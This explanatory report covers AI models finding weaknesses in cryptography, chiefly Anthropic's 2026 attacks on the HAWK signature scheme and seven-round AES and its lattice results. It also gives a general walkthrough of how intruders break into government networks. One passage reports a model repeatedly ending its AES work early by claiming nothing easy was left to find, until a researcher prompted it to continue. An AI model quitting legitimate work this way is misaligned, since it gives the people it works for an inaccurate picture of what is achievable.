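# AI models that attack encryption and government computer systems, and the case for coordinated limits

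## How encryption and computer break-ins work

Encryption uses mathematics to scramble information so that only the holder of the right key can read it. Banks, messaging apps, hospitals and armies depend on it. During 2026 AI models found new weaknesses in several encryption schemes, but no public evidence shows that a model has broken encryption of the strength now recommended. In late November rumours spread that one company's model had cracked 2048-bit RSA, a scheme that guards online banking, but nobody had, as Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. The public record may be incomplete. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), three US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. The agencies did not name the cryptography, and they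 saw no immediate and widespread threat. Most real break-ins bypass encryption. An intruder who has stolen an employee's password, or found a mistake in a program, reads the data where the system has already unscrambled it.

### Symmetric encryption

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the message. The best-known symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES arranges each block of sixteen bytes in a four-by-four grid and puts the grid through a series of rounds. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways, mixes the bytes within each column (except in the last round) and adds material derived from the key. A single round leaves plenty of structure that an attacker can use, so AES applies 10 rounds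 with a 128-bit key and 12 or 14 with longer keys. After 10 rounds, flipping one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the output, in a pattern that nobody can predict without the key.

Designers of symmetric ciphers look for operations that are quick to apply and very messy to untangle, as the cryptographer Matthew Green put it in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). These ciphers don't rely on a single elegant mathematical problem. Green doubted that a large new supply of machine intelligence would by itself change much for them.

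An attacker who knows of no weakness in an encryption scheme has to try keys one by one. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose the attacker's machines can together try 10^18 keys a second. Trying every key would then take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or roughly 10^13 years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through the search. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work. Cryptographers also use this search to measure the strength of other schemes. A scheme has "n bits of security" if the best known attack on it takes about as much work as trying 2^n keys.

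### Public-key cryptography and signatures

With a symmetric cipher, both parties need the same key, but two parties who have never met may have to agree on it over a line that other people can tap. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with pairs of keys. The owner of a pair publishes one key and keeps the other secret. This is safe as long as nobody can compute the secret key from the public one.

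RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, makes its key pairs from prime numbers. For example, take the primes 2 and 11. The owner publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. Someone who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The owner raises 20 to the seventh power, divides by 22 and gets back 4 as the remainder. The owner needed the two primes to find 7, because the second operation undoes the first only if 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10. Anyone who can factor 22 into 2 and 11 can calculate the secret number the same way. Real RSA keys use the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and no known method lets ordinary computers factor such a product in a useful time.

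Elliptic-curve schemes use a different one-way calculation, based on a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. The calculation starts from an agreed point G and adds it to itself k times. Repeated doubling makes this quick even when k is enormous, but nobody knows a fast way to work back from the result to k on an ordinary computer. The number k is the secret key and the resulting point is the public key. If Alice has the secret number a and Bob has b, they send each other the points aG and bG. Alice adds Bob's point to itself a times, Bob adds Alice's point to itself b times, and both get the same point, abG. An eavesdropper who sees aG and bG cannot work out abG from them. Alice and Bob turn abG into an AES key and use symmetric encryption, which is much faster, for the rest of the conversation.

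The same kind of key pair can also be used to sign documents. The signer condenses a document into a short number and combines it with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. A browser checks a signature to confirm that it has reached the genuine website, and a computer checks one before it installs an update. An attacker who breaks a signature scheme can therefore pose as a bank or a software company, while breaking a key-agreement scheme lets the attacker read secrets.

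Public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of hard problems. Green listed factoring, the elliptic-curve problem, problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and some from the theory of error-correcting codes. He argued on Cryptography Engineering that too few people have worked on these problems, even on RSA, to be certain that no better attack exists. If AI models find a serious, unexpected weakness in encryption, it is more likely to be in the public-key part.

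### What "broken" can mean

Cryptographers call a scheme broken, or at least weakened, based on findings that differ greatly in what they let an attacker do.

Much published work on breaking encryption attacks a weakened version of a cipher. Researchers cut AES from ten rounds to seven or fewer and look for any attack that needs fewer resources than the best one so far, because the gap between the longest version they can attack and the full cipher is a measure of its safety margin. In 2026, a model from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found an attack of this kind on seven-round AES. Nobody could carry it out in practice, even against that weakened version.

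An asymptotic result describes how fast the computing resources needed for an attack grow as keys get longer. Such a result can advance mathematics without making any key in use less safe. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that weakening the assumption that a problem is hard does not necessarily break a standard that relies on it.

A practical key recovery attack finds the secret key using existing equipment. An attack broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for new standards, in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Key size also affects whether key recovery is practical. The 2026 attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, recovers keys within hours, but only for a weakened instance that HAWK's designers had set as a challenge.

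A sound encryption scheme can still fail if the program that runs it has a mistake. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library of encryption code that a large part of the web relied on. The mistake let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes contained secret keys, without exploiting any flaw in the mathematics of RSA or AES. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to find errors of this kind in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in the schemes themselves. Programmers can correct a library and send out an update, but a bad enough flaw in the mathematics forces everyone who uses the scheme to move to another one.

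A practical break is also the easiest kind to verify. When the engineer Eric Lu factored a 260-digit challenge number in September 2026, he posted one of its two prime factors. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that anyone could confirm the claim by division. The same list of challenge numbers includes a 2048-bit one. Someone who could break 2048-bit RSA could prove it by publishing that number's factors, and no one has, though a person with a secret method might prefer to keep quiet.

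### Asymptotic and concrete cost

Suppose the best known attack on an encryption scheme takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and a mathematician finds a new one that takes n^20 steps. Cryptographers call the old attack exponential and the new one polynomial. A polynomial attack is always faster than an exponential one once keys are large enough. With keys of size 100, however, the old attack takes 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, and the new one takes 100^20, or 10^40, so the new attack is about eight billion times slower. At size 200, the old attack takes about 10^60 steps and the new one about 10^46. The two attacks take equally many steps near size 144, so the new one doesn't help an attacker against smaller keys.

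Anthropic's November 2026 result on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards describes a method that remains considerably slower than existing techniques at the key sizes in real use, according to a company statement quoted in IT Masters Mag's *Anthropic y criptografía poscuántica*. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) calls the method a "galactic algorithm", mathematicians' term for one that is faster than the alternatives only on impractically large problems. Such results still deserve attention because they reveal structure in a problem that people had hoped had none, and someone may later reduce the size at which the method becomes faster.

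Factoring can also become faster and cheaper without new mathematics. In 1991, it took a few days on a $500,000 machine to factor RSA-100, a challenge number of 330 bits. Cook (2025), in *Factoring RSA100*, did it in about 23 minutes with free software. The record in 2020 was an 829-bit number, which took a French and American team the equivalent of 2,700 years on one powerful processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The number Lu factored in 2026 had 862 bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reported that he took a long-known algorithm, rewrote the computationally heavy parts for graphics processors with the help of AI coding agents (models that use tools over many steps), and used about 4,900 processor-days, worth some $414,000. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of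 what it would have with the best public work.

Even with factoring ten times cheaper, a 2048-bit RSA key remains far out of reach. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at about 74 bits of security and a 2048-bit key at about 107, so the longer key is roughly 10^10 times harder to break. At Lu's prices, breaking it would cost about $4 quadrillion, some thirty times the world's annual economic output. This estimate assumes that the best factoring algorithm stays the best, which a mathematical discovery could change. Better engineering endangers the short keys still used in old equipment. Thoughtworks mentioned an Anthropic researcher who used Claude and spare graphics processors to break a weaker RSA key in ten days.

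### Quantum computers and stored data

A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1, in calculations designed so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. This brings no great advantage for most tasks, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors large numbers quickly and also solves the elliptic-curve problem. A sufficiently large quantum computer would therefore break both main types of public-key cryptography used today. AES would be much less affected. The best general quantum search needs about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key, those steps must run in sequence, and a 256-bit key restores the security margin.

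Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is the family of public-key schemes that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum ones. In 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on lattices, as did most of the proposed standards described in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2024). A lattice is the set of points one can reach by adding and subtracting whole copies of a few given vectors. In the plane, for example, (5, 8) and (3, 5) can be combined to make the much shorter vector (1, 0), but the combination is not obvious: five copies of (5, 8) minus eight copies of (3, 5). A computer finds such short vectors at once in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions every known method takes too long to be practical, even on a quantum computer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured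 lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern lets a short list of numbers stand in for a very large table. This keeps keys small, but attackers may also be able to exploit the pattern.

Experts disagree about when a big enough quantum computer will exist. According to Fierce Network's *Q-Day just got closer*, in 2026 the start-up Oratomic estimated that as few as 10,000 qubits of one design could break both 2048-bit RSA and the common elliptic curve P-256, and Google announced a quantum attack on elliptic curves that needs far fewer resources. *Post quantum roadmap*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, took this as reason to expect the machine well before the usual estimates of 2035 or later. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda said he could not judge the physics himself and relied on specialists, including two at Google who had set 2029 as their deadline. Cook, however,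 observed that quantum computers cannot yet factor 21 without cheating. That fairly describes the hardware of 2026, while the 10,000-qubit estimate concerns a machine that no one has built.

For some data, the exact date when the encryption can be broken hardly matters, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and store it cheaply until then. Cloudflare and others call this "harvest now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already doing it. If someone intercepts an encrypted personnel file in 2026 that has to stay secret for 25 years, and a suitable quantum computer appears in 2035, the file will be exposed for the last 16 of those years. Switching to post-quantum encryption in 2030 would protect later traffic but not the copy. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*,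 Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam therefore recommends asking how long the data must stay secret and whether the algorithm will hold for all of that time. He was referring to AI-assisted cryptanalysis (the search for ways to defeat a scheme without the key) as well as quantum computers, and the same calculation applies to both.

An attacker gains little by recording signed logins now, because forging a signature requires a quantum computer at the time of the attack. Once such a computer exists, every remote-login key that relies on the old signature schemes could let an attacker in, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. More than half of the human traffic through Cloudflare already uses post-quantum key agreement, and the company now worries more about forged credentials than about eavesdropping.

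### How a break-in unfolds

A mid-sized government agency might have a public website, a gateway through which staff log in from home, and a few hundred office computers. An attacker begins with reconnaissance, learning which programs and versions can be reached from the internet, who works at the agency, and what its email addresses look like. Much of this information is public, and looking it up sets off no alarm.

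Attackers can first get into a system through the people who use it. They may send a forged email that tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake page, or try a password that leaked from another site where the employee also used it. They can also get in through a flaw, which is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its maker never intended. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A patch is the maker's fix for a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so defenders have no patch to install.

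Most intruders do not need a zero-day, because they can use known flaws on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Once a patch is released, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, used that flaw to get into unpatched computers around the world and disrupted dozens of hospital trusts in England.

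The first account or machine an attacker gains usually has limited access. The attacker then seeks the rights of an administrator, who can read other people's files and switch off security software. A second flaw may provide those rights, or a password that somebody left in a script. The attacker then moves from one computer to the next, often using stolen credentials and the agency's own maintenance tools so that the activity looks like ordinary work. The main target is the server that manages everyone's accounts, because whoever controls it can open nearly everything else.

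The last stage of a break-in depends on the attacker's motive. Spies quietly copy data and leave themselves a way back in. Criminals often scramble the agency's files with strong encryption and demand money for the key. Saboteurs delete files or stop machinery. Defenders have a chance to notice the attack at every stage, and an attacker who fails at one has to find another route or give up.

Strong encryption does little to stop most of these break-ins. It protects the data on a lost laptop and traffic crossing the internet. But a database has to decrypt a record before showing it to a clerk, and it will do the same for anyone who logs in as that clerk.

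### Why government systems are exposed

Governments run a lot of old software. Tax and benefit systems can be decades old. Agencies tend to keep them as long as they work, because few people still understand the code and a failed replacement could stop payments to millions. Eventually the supplier stops issuing patches. Thoughtworks saw the greatest exposure in legacy systems like these, where changing the encryption means changing the code.

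Agencies are also slow to install available patches. A patch can break a service that has to run day and night, so staff test it first and wait for a maintenance window. An agency without a full list of its own machines will also miss some. These delays become more dangerous as attacks get faster. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). AI also adds to defenders' work. Anthropic observed that models now find so many bugs that the people who confirm and fix them struggle to keep up.

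Contractors give intruders another way in, because they hold accounts and data on machines that the agency does not control. Intruders used a contractor's credentials to take the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft discovered in 2015. When members of Congress asked why the agency had not encrypted the data, a homeland security official answered that encryption would not have helped, because the intruders had valid logins. Five years later, in the SolarWinds attack, spies added their own code to a supplier's network-management program before the supplier signed the update. The signature was therefore genuine and passed every check, and customers, including at least nine US federal agencies, installed the back door.

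## Attacks by AI models on AES and HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic schemes themselves, which its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One roughly halves the strength of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The other speeds up a known attack on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affects any system in use.

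### How HAWK signs

HAWK's secret key is an unusual set of vectors that generates a simple lattice, the square grid of points with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, for example, the vectors (5, 8) and (3, 5) generate the whole grid. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives 25 + 64 = 89 for (5, 8) with itself, 34 for (3, 5) with itself, and 55 for the two vectors together. These three numbers fix the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, but not their directions. HAWK's public key consists of numbers like these.

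To sign a document, the owner turns it into a target point and uses the secret vectors to find a lattice point unusually close to it. Anyone can check the distance with the public numbers. A forger needs vectors that produce those numbers (89, 34 and 55), and (8, 5) and (5, 3) would work as well as the originals. In two dimensions, trial and error would find such a pair in a few minutes. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes proposed for real use, works in 1,024 dimensions, where the same search, known as the lattice isomorphism problem, seemed hopeless. HAWK-256 is the weakened challenge version.

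### The symmetry that the model found

To keep its keys short, HAWK packs coordinates into polynomials such as 3 + 2x − x² + 4x³. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of every odd power, so this polynomial becomes 3 − 2x − x² − 4x³. In HAWK's arithmetic, adding or multiplying two polynomials and then replacing x with −x gives the same result as making the replacement in both first.

Van Gent and Pulles had already shown in *HAWK* (2025) that an attacker who knew a suitable extra symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's bits of security. They left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry from the public key. Earlier attacks on related schemes had all used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, and NIST's reviewers had noted that those techniques did not seem to apply to HAWK.

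The attack by Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, uses the sign flip. Some matrix V turns the secret key B into the flipped key B′ (BV = B′). An attacker who does not know B cannot calculate V directly, but V satisfies equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. For HAWK-256, the new lattice has 258 shortest vectors. A check for odd and even entries picks out V and its negative, and van Gent and Pulles's method then turns V into a key that can sign messages.

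The work needed to find short vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions reduces it sharply. Straznickas and Weis prove that recovering a HAWK-512 key takes at most 2^108 elementary operations, down from 2^150, and that recovering a HAWK-1024 key takes at most 2^182, down from 2^288. These reductions are smaller than Anthropic's statement that the attack cuts the key strength in half would imply. A less rigorous estimate, made with the method HAWK's designers used, gives about 2^81 and 2^147 operations, which supports the statement. Under both estimates, the attack still takes exponential time.

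The attack is practical against HAWK-256. Straznickas and Weis recovered working secret keys for two public keys they had generated with HAWK's official software, and every attempt succeeded. Two runs on the same public key returned different secret keys, both of which produced valid signatures. Each recovery took a few hours on a 96-core server. On toy versions a quarter and half the size of HAWK-256, the program took 19 seconds and 8.6 minutes on a single core. If all 96 cores were busy throughout, going from the half-size version to HAWK-256 multiplied the computation by a thousand or more. The researchers did not attempt HAWK-512.

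### Why other lattice schemes survive

Falcon, a signature scheme that NIST is turning into a standard, uses the same polynomials as HAWK, so the sign flip exists there too. But a Falcon public key does not reveal the lengths and angles of the secret vectors. Without them, an attacker cannot write down half of the equations for V and must search the full-size lattice. Falcon's arithmetic also makes V far longer, so it no longer stands out as a shortest vector. ML-KEM and ML-DSA hide their secrets behind small random errors, and their public keys do not reveal such lengths and angles either.

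The lattice isomorphism problem itself remains unbroken. *Beyond LWE* (2026), an outside assessment, attributes the weakness to the extra algebraic structure that HAWK adds to the problem. Some other number systems have no equivalent of the sign flip. A scheme built on one of them would escape the attack, although Straznickas and Weis expect a weaker variant to shorten the search even there.

The attack ended HAWK's candidacy in NIST's signature competition, where it had been the only lattice scheme left in the third round. HAWK left on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). Its designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but Green pointed out on Cryptography Engineering that efficiency was the whole reason to prefer HAWK over its rivals. Larger keys may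 not have restored its security anyway. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) claim a polynomial-time key recovery, though their argument depends on four unproven assumptions.

### Meeting in the middle of AES

The seven-round attack on AES treats the cipher as a core of four rounds with three more around it. The attacker has the key's owner encrypt 256 messages that differ only in one byte, which takes every value from 0 to 255. If the attacker could see one particular byte as it leaves the core for each message, those bytes would form a 256-byte sequence. There are 2^2048 such sequences, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole sequence.

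An attacker can therefore list the possible sequences in a table in advance. The attacker then guesses the parts of the key used in the outer rounds, undoes those rounds and looks up the resulting sequence in the table. A correct guess yields a sequence in the table, and a wrong one almost never does. Cryptographers call this a meet-in-the-middle attack because the table and the partial decryption meet at the core.

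Building a table of 2^200 entries takes far more work than trying all 2^128 keys, so later researchers shrank it. In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir also avoided having to guess one key byte. That byte only changed the order of the sequence, so they recorded how often each value occurred and ignored the order. Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013), reduced the whole attack to 2^99 steps. It still involved nine bytes of key material. Relations between the messages narrowed eight of them to 2^16 combinations, but the ninth could take any value, which multiplied the work by 256.

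### The guess that the model removed

The ninth byte causes a problem at the step where AES replaces each byte using a fixed table. The table is built by taking the reciprocal of each byte, in a number system with 256 elements, and then applying a fixed scrambling step. Because of the reciprocal, a value d from the prepared table corresponds to s²/d + s on the attacker's side, where s is an unknown byte. Once each d is replaced by its reciprocal, the two lists of values therefore differ only by an unknown multiplication and an unknown shift.

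Temperature scales differ in the same way. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 in Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales, and someone who knew neither scale could use this to match the readings. Claude's "Möbius bridge" is a fingerprint made from ratios of this kind, combined over all pairs of values so that the order doesn't matter. It is the same whatever the ninth key byte is, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte.

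Calculated in the obvious way, the new fingerprint takes about half a million table lookups, compared with 1,280 for each guess in the old attack. This extra work would have outweighed the saving from removing a factor of 256 and made the attack slightly slower. The model found shortcuts that cut the number of lookups to about 390. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, put the attack's running time between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how the lookups are counted. Anthropic described the gain as 200 to 800 times, which is about 7.6 to 9.6 bits.

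| Attack on AES-128 | Rounds | Messages encrypted | Time (encryptions) | Memory (16-byte blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derbez and colleagues, 2013 | 7 | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| Nasr and Carlini, 2026 | 7 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^90 |
| 2013 attack, costs balanced | 7 | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
| 2026 attack, costs balanced | 7 | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 | 2^96.1 |
| Trying every key | 10 | 1 or 2 | 2^128 | almost none |

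Machines that perform 10^18 encryptions a second would need about 20,000 years for the calculations in the 2013 attack and between 24 and 104 years for those in the new one. But the owner of the key would first have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take the same machines 1.3 million years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the data is the bottleneck and that, measured by its largest requirement, this version is no better than the old attack. Trading data for memory gives a balanced version that improves on its 2013 counterpart by 2.7 bits, or about 6.5 times. The new attack does not affect the full ten-round AES-128, where the best attack saves about two bits compared with trying every key.

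### Who did what

For HAWK, one researcher supervised several copies of Claude that had mathematical software and published papers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. One copy discarded the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after the two exchanged messages, both endorsed it. The discovery and the checks took about 60 hours.

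Claude ended its early runs on AES with messages saying that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, and Claude rewrote the program that organised its work so that it would look for new ideas. This led to some progress on six rounds. The researcher then changed the target to seven rounds and, over the next day or so, sent three more messages that steered Claude away from easy attacks and from switching to another cipher. Claude found the bridge three days into this stage. By the time the attack was finished, Claude had written a billion tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text).

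Nasr and Carlini describe the discovery as completely autonomous. That is fair for the mathematics, but *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent explanation of the result, points out that the model did not choose to study AES or to publish. People picked the problem, turned down easier ones and decided when a result was good enough. Anthropic estimated that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing. It did not say how many runs failed, so the cost of a typical attempt is hard to judge.

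The model produced the AES result in about a week, but two researchers, neither of them trained as a cryptographer, needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to become confident in it. Since nobody can run the full attack, they tried it on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and checked part of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run the code and see whether the resulting key can sign messages. Anthropic sent that attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they helped verify it and corrected the credit given to earlier work. Straznickas and Weis acknowledge that credit is harder to get right when a model has supplied the ideas.

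### What outside cryptographers made of it

Green considered the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He also found it telling that the model needed no fundamentally new mathematics and instead applied existing tools more thoroughly than people had. He called the AES result a modest improvement and doubted whether its speedup was entirely real, because it exists only on paper. Nasr and Carlini had timed the main components of the old and new attacks, which partly addresses this doubt, but running the full attack will remain infeasible.

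Anthropic concluded that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. Green's verdict was "pretty damn impressive", though short of superintelligent. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) more cautiously described the results as early and worth watching.

Less studied ciphers may be more vulnerable to attacks by AI models. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, with 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs on a desktop computer, according to Anthropic, which had yet to publish the details. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. On SHA-1, a widely studied hash function that condenses data into a short number, it improved on earlier attacks by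 less than a factor of ten. These results fit Green's point about thoroughness, since the model made its largest gains where fewer people had looked.

Scrutiny does not always find a weakness, and work in October 2026 on the origin of the seeds for the elliptic curve P-256 and its relatives found none. The seeds are long numbers used to generate the curves, and the NSA supplied them in the 1990s without explaining how it had chosen them. Critics have long wondered whether the agency searched for seeds that gave curves with a hidden flaw.

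### Testing models on many schemes at once

The two published attacks show what a model can do with expensive computing and a persistent supervisor, but not how often it would succeed on schemes it had not picked. A week before Anthropic's announcement, researchers from the company and four universities released *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 tasks in which models try to break encryption and signature schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier. They broke between six and twelve of the full-strength schemes in the harder tier. One of the five was Mythos 5, an update of the model used in the HAWK and AES attacks. Schneier's post presented those attacks as products of the benchmark, but Anthropic's account describes separate projects.

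High scores on the easier tier could partly reflect memory, since the models were trained on much of the published cryptanalysis. One of the schemes, AIMer, allowed a check on this because researchers had published an attack on its core too recently for any of the five models to have been trained on it. AIMer is a signature scheme that won a South Korean competition. The attack works when someone misuses AIMer by reusing a secret key with different values of a public number called the initialization vector, and it gets easier as the attacker sees more of these values.

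Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded when they could use as many vectors as they wanted, which was about 256. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and with 25. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method with any number of vectors. Every successful run used a more elementary attack, so the models had probably worked it out for themselves. That attack stopped working when there were too few vectors.

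## AI results on the mathematics behind encryption

In the autumn of 2026, AI models produced results on the mathematical problems that families of encryption schemes depend on. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles, and Anthropic released its own proof. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which underlie the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main paper describes a quantum attack that beats every earlier attack once keys are large enough. All of these results are asymptotic, and at the key sizes in use the new methods are slower than the old ones.

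### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Suppose Alice's secret is the numbers 3 and 5, and she keeps only remainders after division by 17. She multiplies the secret numbers by 4 and 7 and adds the products, which gives 47 and leaves a remainder of 13. With the multipliers 9 and 2, she gets 37, which leaves 3. If she published the multipliers and the remainders, anyone could recover her secret with school algebra. So she adds a small random error to each remainder and publishes 14 and 2 instead. The same algebra now gives 5 and 4 rather than her secret, 3 and 5.

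An attacker with more of these equations could try all 289 possible pairs and keep the one that nearly fits every equation. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, uses 512 secret numbers between −3 and 3, which allow about 2^1437 combinations, too many for anyone to try.

A faster method uses lattices. Without the errors, each possible secret would produce a point of a lattice. The published remainders lie close to the real secret's point, so the attacker looks for the lattice point nearest to them. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) explains that the difficulty depends on which vectors describe the lattice. Short vectors at nearly right angles make the search easier, but an attacker starts with long ones that point in similar directions.

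The LLL algorithm, published in 1982, quickly turns long vectors into shorter ones, but in hundreds of dimensions the results are still too long to break ML-KEM. In 2023, two cryptographers made LLL-style methods much more efficient. Chris Peikert, a lattice specialist at the University of Michigan, told Quanta Magazine at the time that there were still surprises in a problem people had worked on for so long.

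### Rings and modules

In plain LWE, the multipliers form a table of unrelated random numbers. With 512 secret numbers and 512 equations, the table has 262,144 entries. Ring-LWE generates the table from a single polynomial. For example, 3 + 2x − x² + 4x³ has coefficients (3, 2, −1, 4). If x⁴ counts as −1, multiplying by x gives −4 + 3x + 2x² − x³, with coefficients (−4, 3, 2, −1). Each multiplication by x shifts the coefficients one place to the right and moves the last one to the front with its sign flipped. Repeating this produces every row of the table, so 4 numbers determine all 16 entries.

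ML-KEM and ML-DSA use Module-LWE, which arranges several such polynomials in a small grid. The grid's size depends on the degree n (the number of coefficients in each polynomial) and the rank k (the number of polynomials in the secret). ML-KEM-512 has n = 256 and k = 2, so its grid holds four polynomials, or 1,024 numbers, instead of the 262,144 in a plain LWE matrix of the same dimension.

This structure keeps lattice encryption practical. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, count 2,272 bytes of traffic for one key agreement with ML-KEM-768, the middle size, against 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve. FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme built on plain LWE, needs about 31,000 bytes. But the structure also gives the lattice a symmetry that an attacker might exploit. Multiplying any point of the lattice by x produces another point of the same lattice.

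### The quantum attack on module lattices

Unreleased Claude models found the new attack, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic describes it in a paper whose title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank*. A module lattice is a lattice with the repeating structure of Module-LWE. The attack covers module lattices built from polynomials like the one above, in which n is a power of two and x^n counts as −1.

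The attack takes about n^(poly(k) log n) steps, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Here poly(k) is some polynomial in k, such as k² or k⁴. The group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. Anthropic sent the results to several of them two weeks before publication.

If k stays fixed and every hidden constant equals one, the running time is n^(log n), with the logarithm in base 2. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. An exponential attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. Mathematicians call n^(log n) quasi-polynomial because it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

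CIRG attributes the speedup to the algebraic structure. Anthropic failed to find a faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which supports this explanation. The best proven running times for those lattices on ordinary computers are still exponential. Researchers have reduced them from 2^n to about 2^(n/2), where n here is the full dimension of the lattice. *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (2026) claims to go below that.

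### Why the attack costs more than 2^1000

CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest sizes of the two standards. It reached this figure after using AI models to optimise the attack, and it made assumptions favourable to the attacker. The simplified formula makes ML-KEM look breakable because it gives a much smaller number. With n = 256, the base-2 logarithm of n is 8, and 256^8 is 2^64. Machines that perform 10^18 operations a second would complete that many in about 18 seconds.

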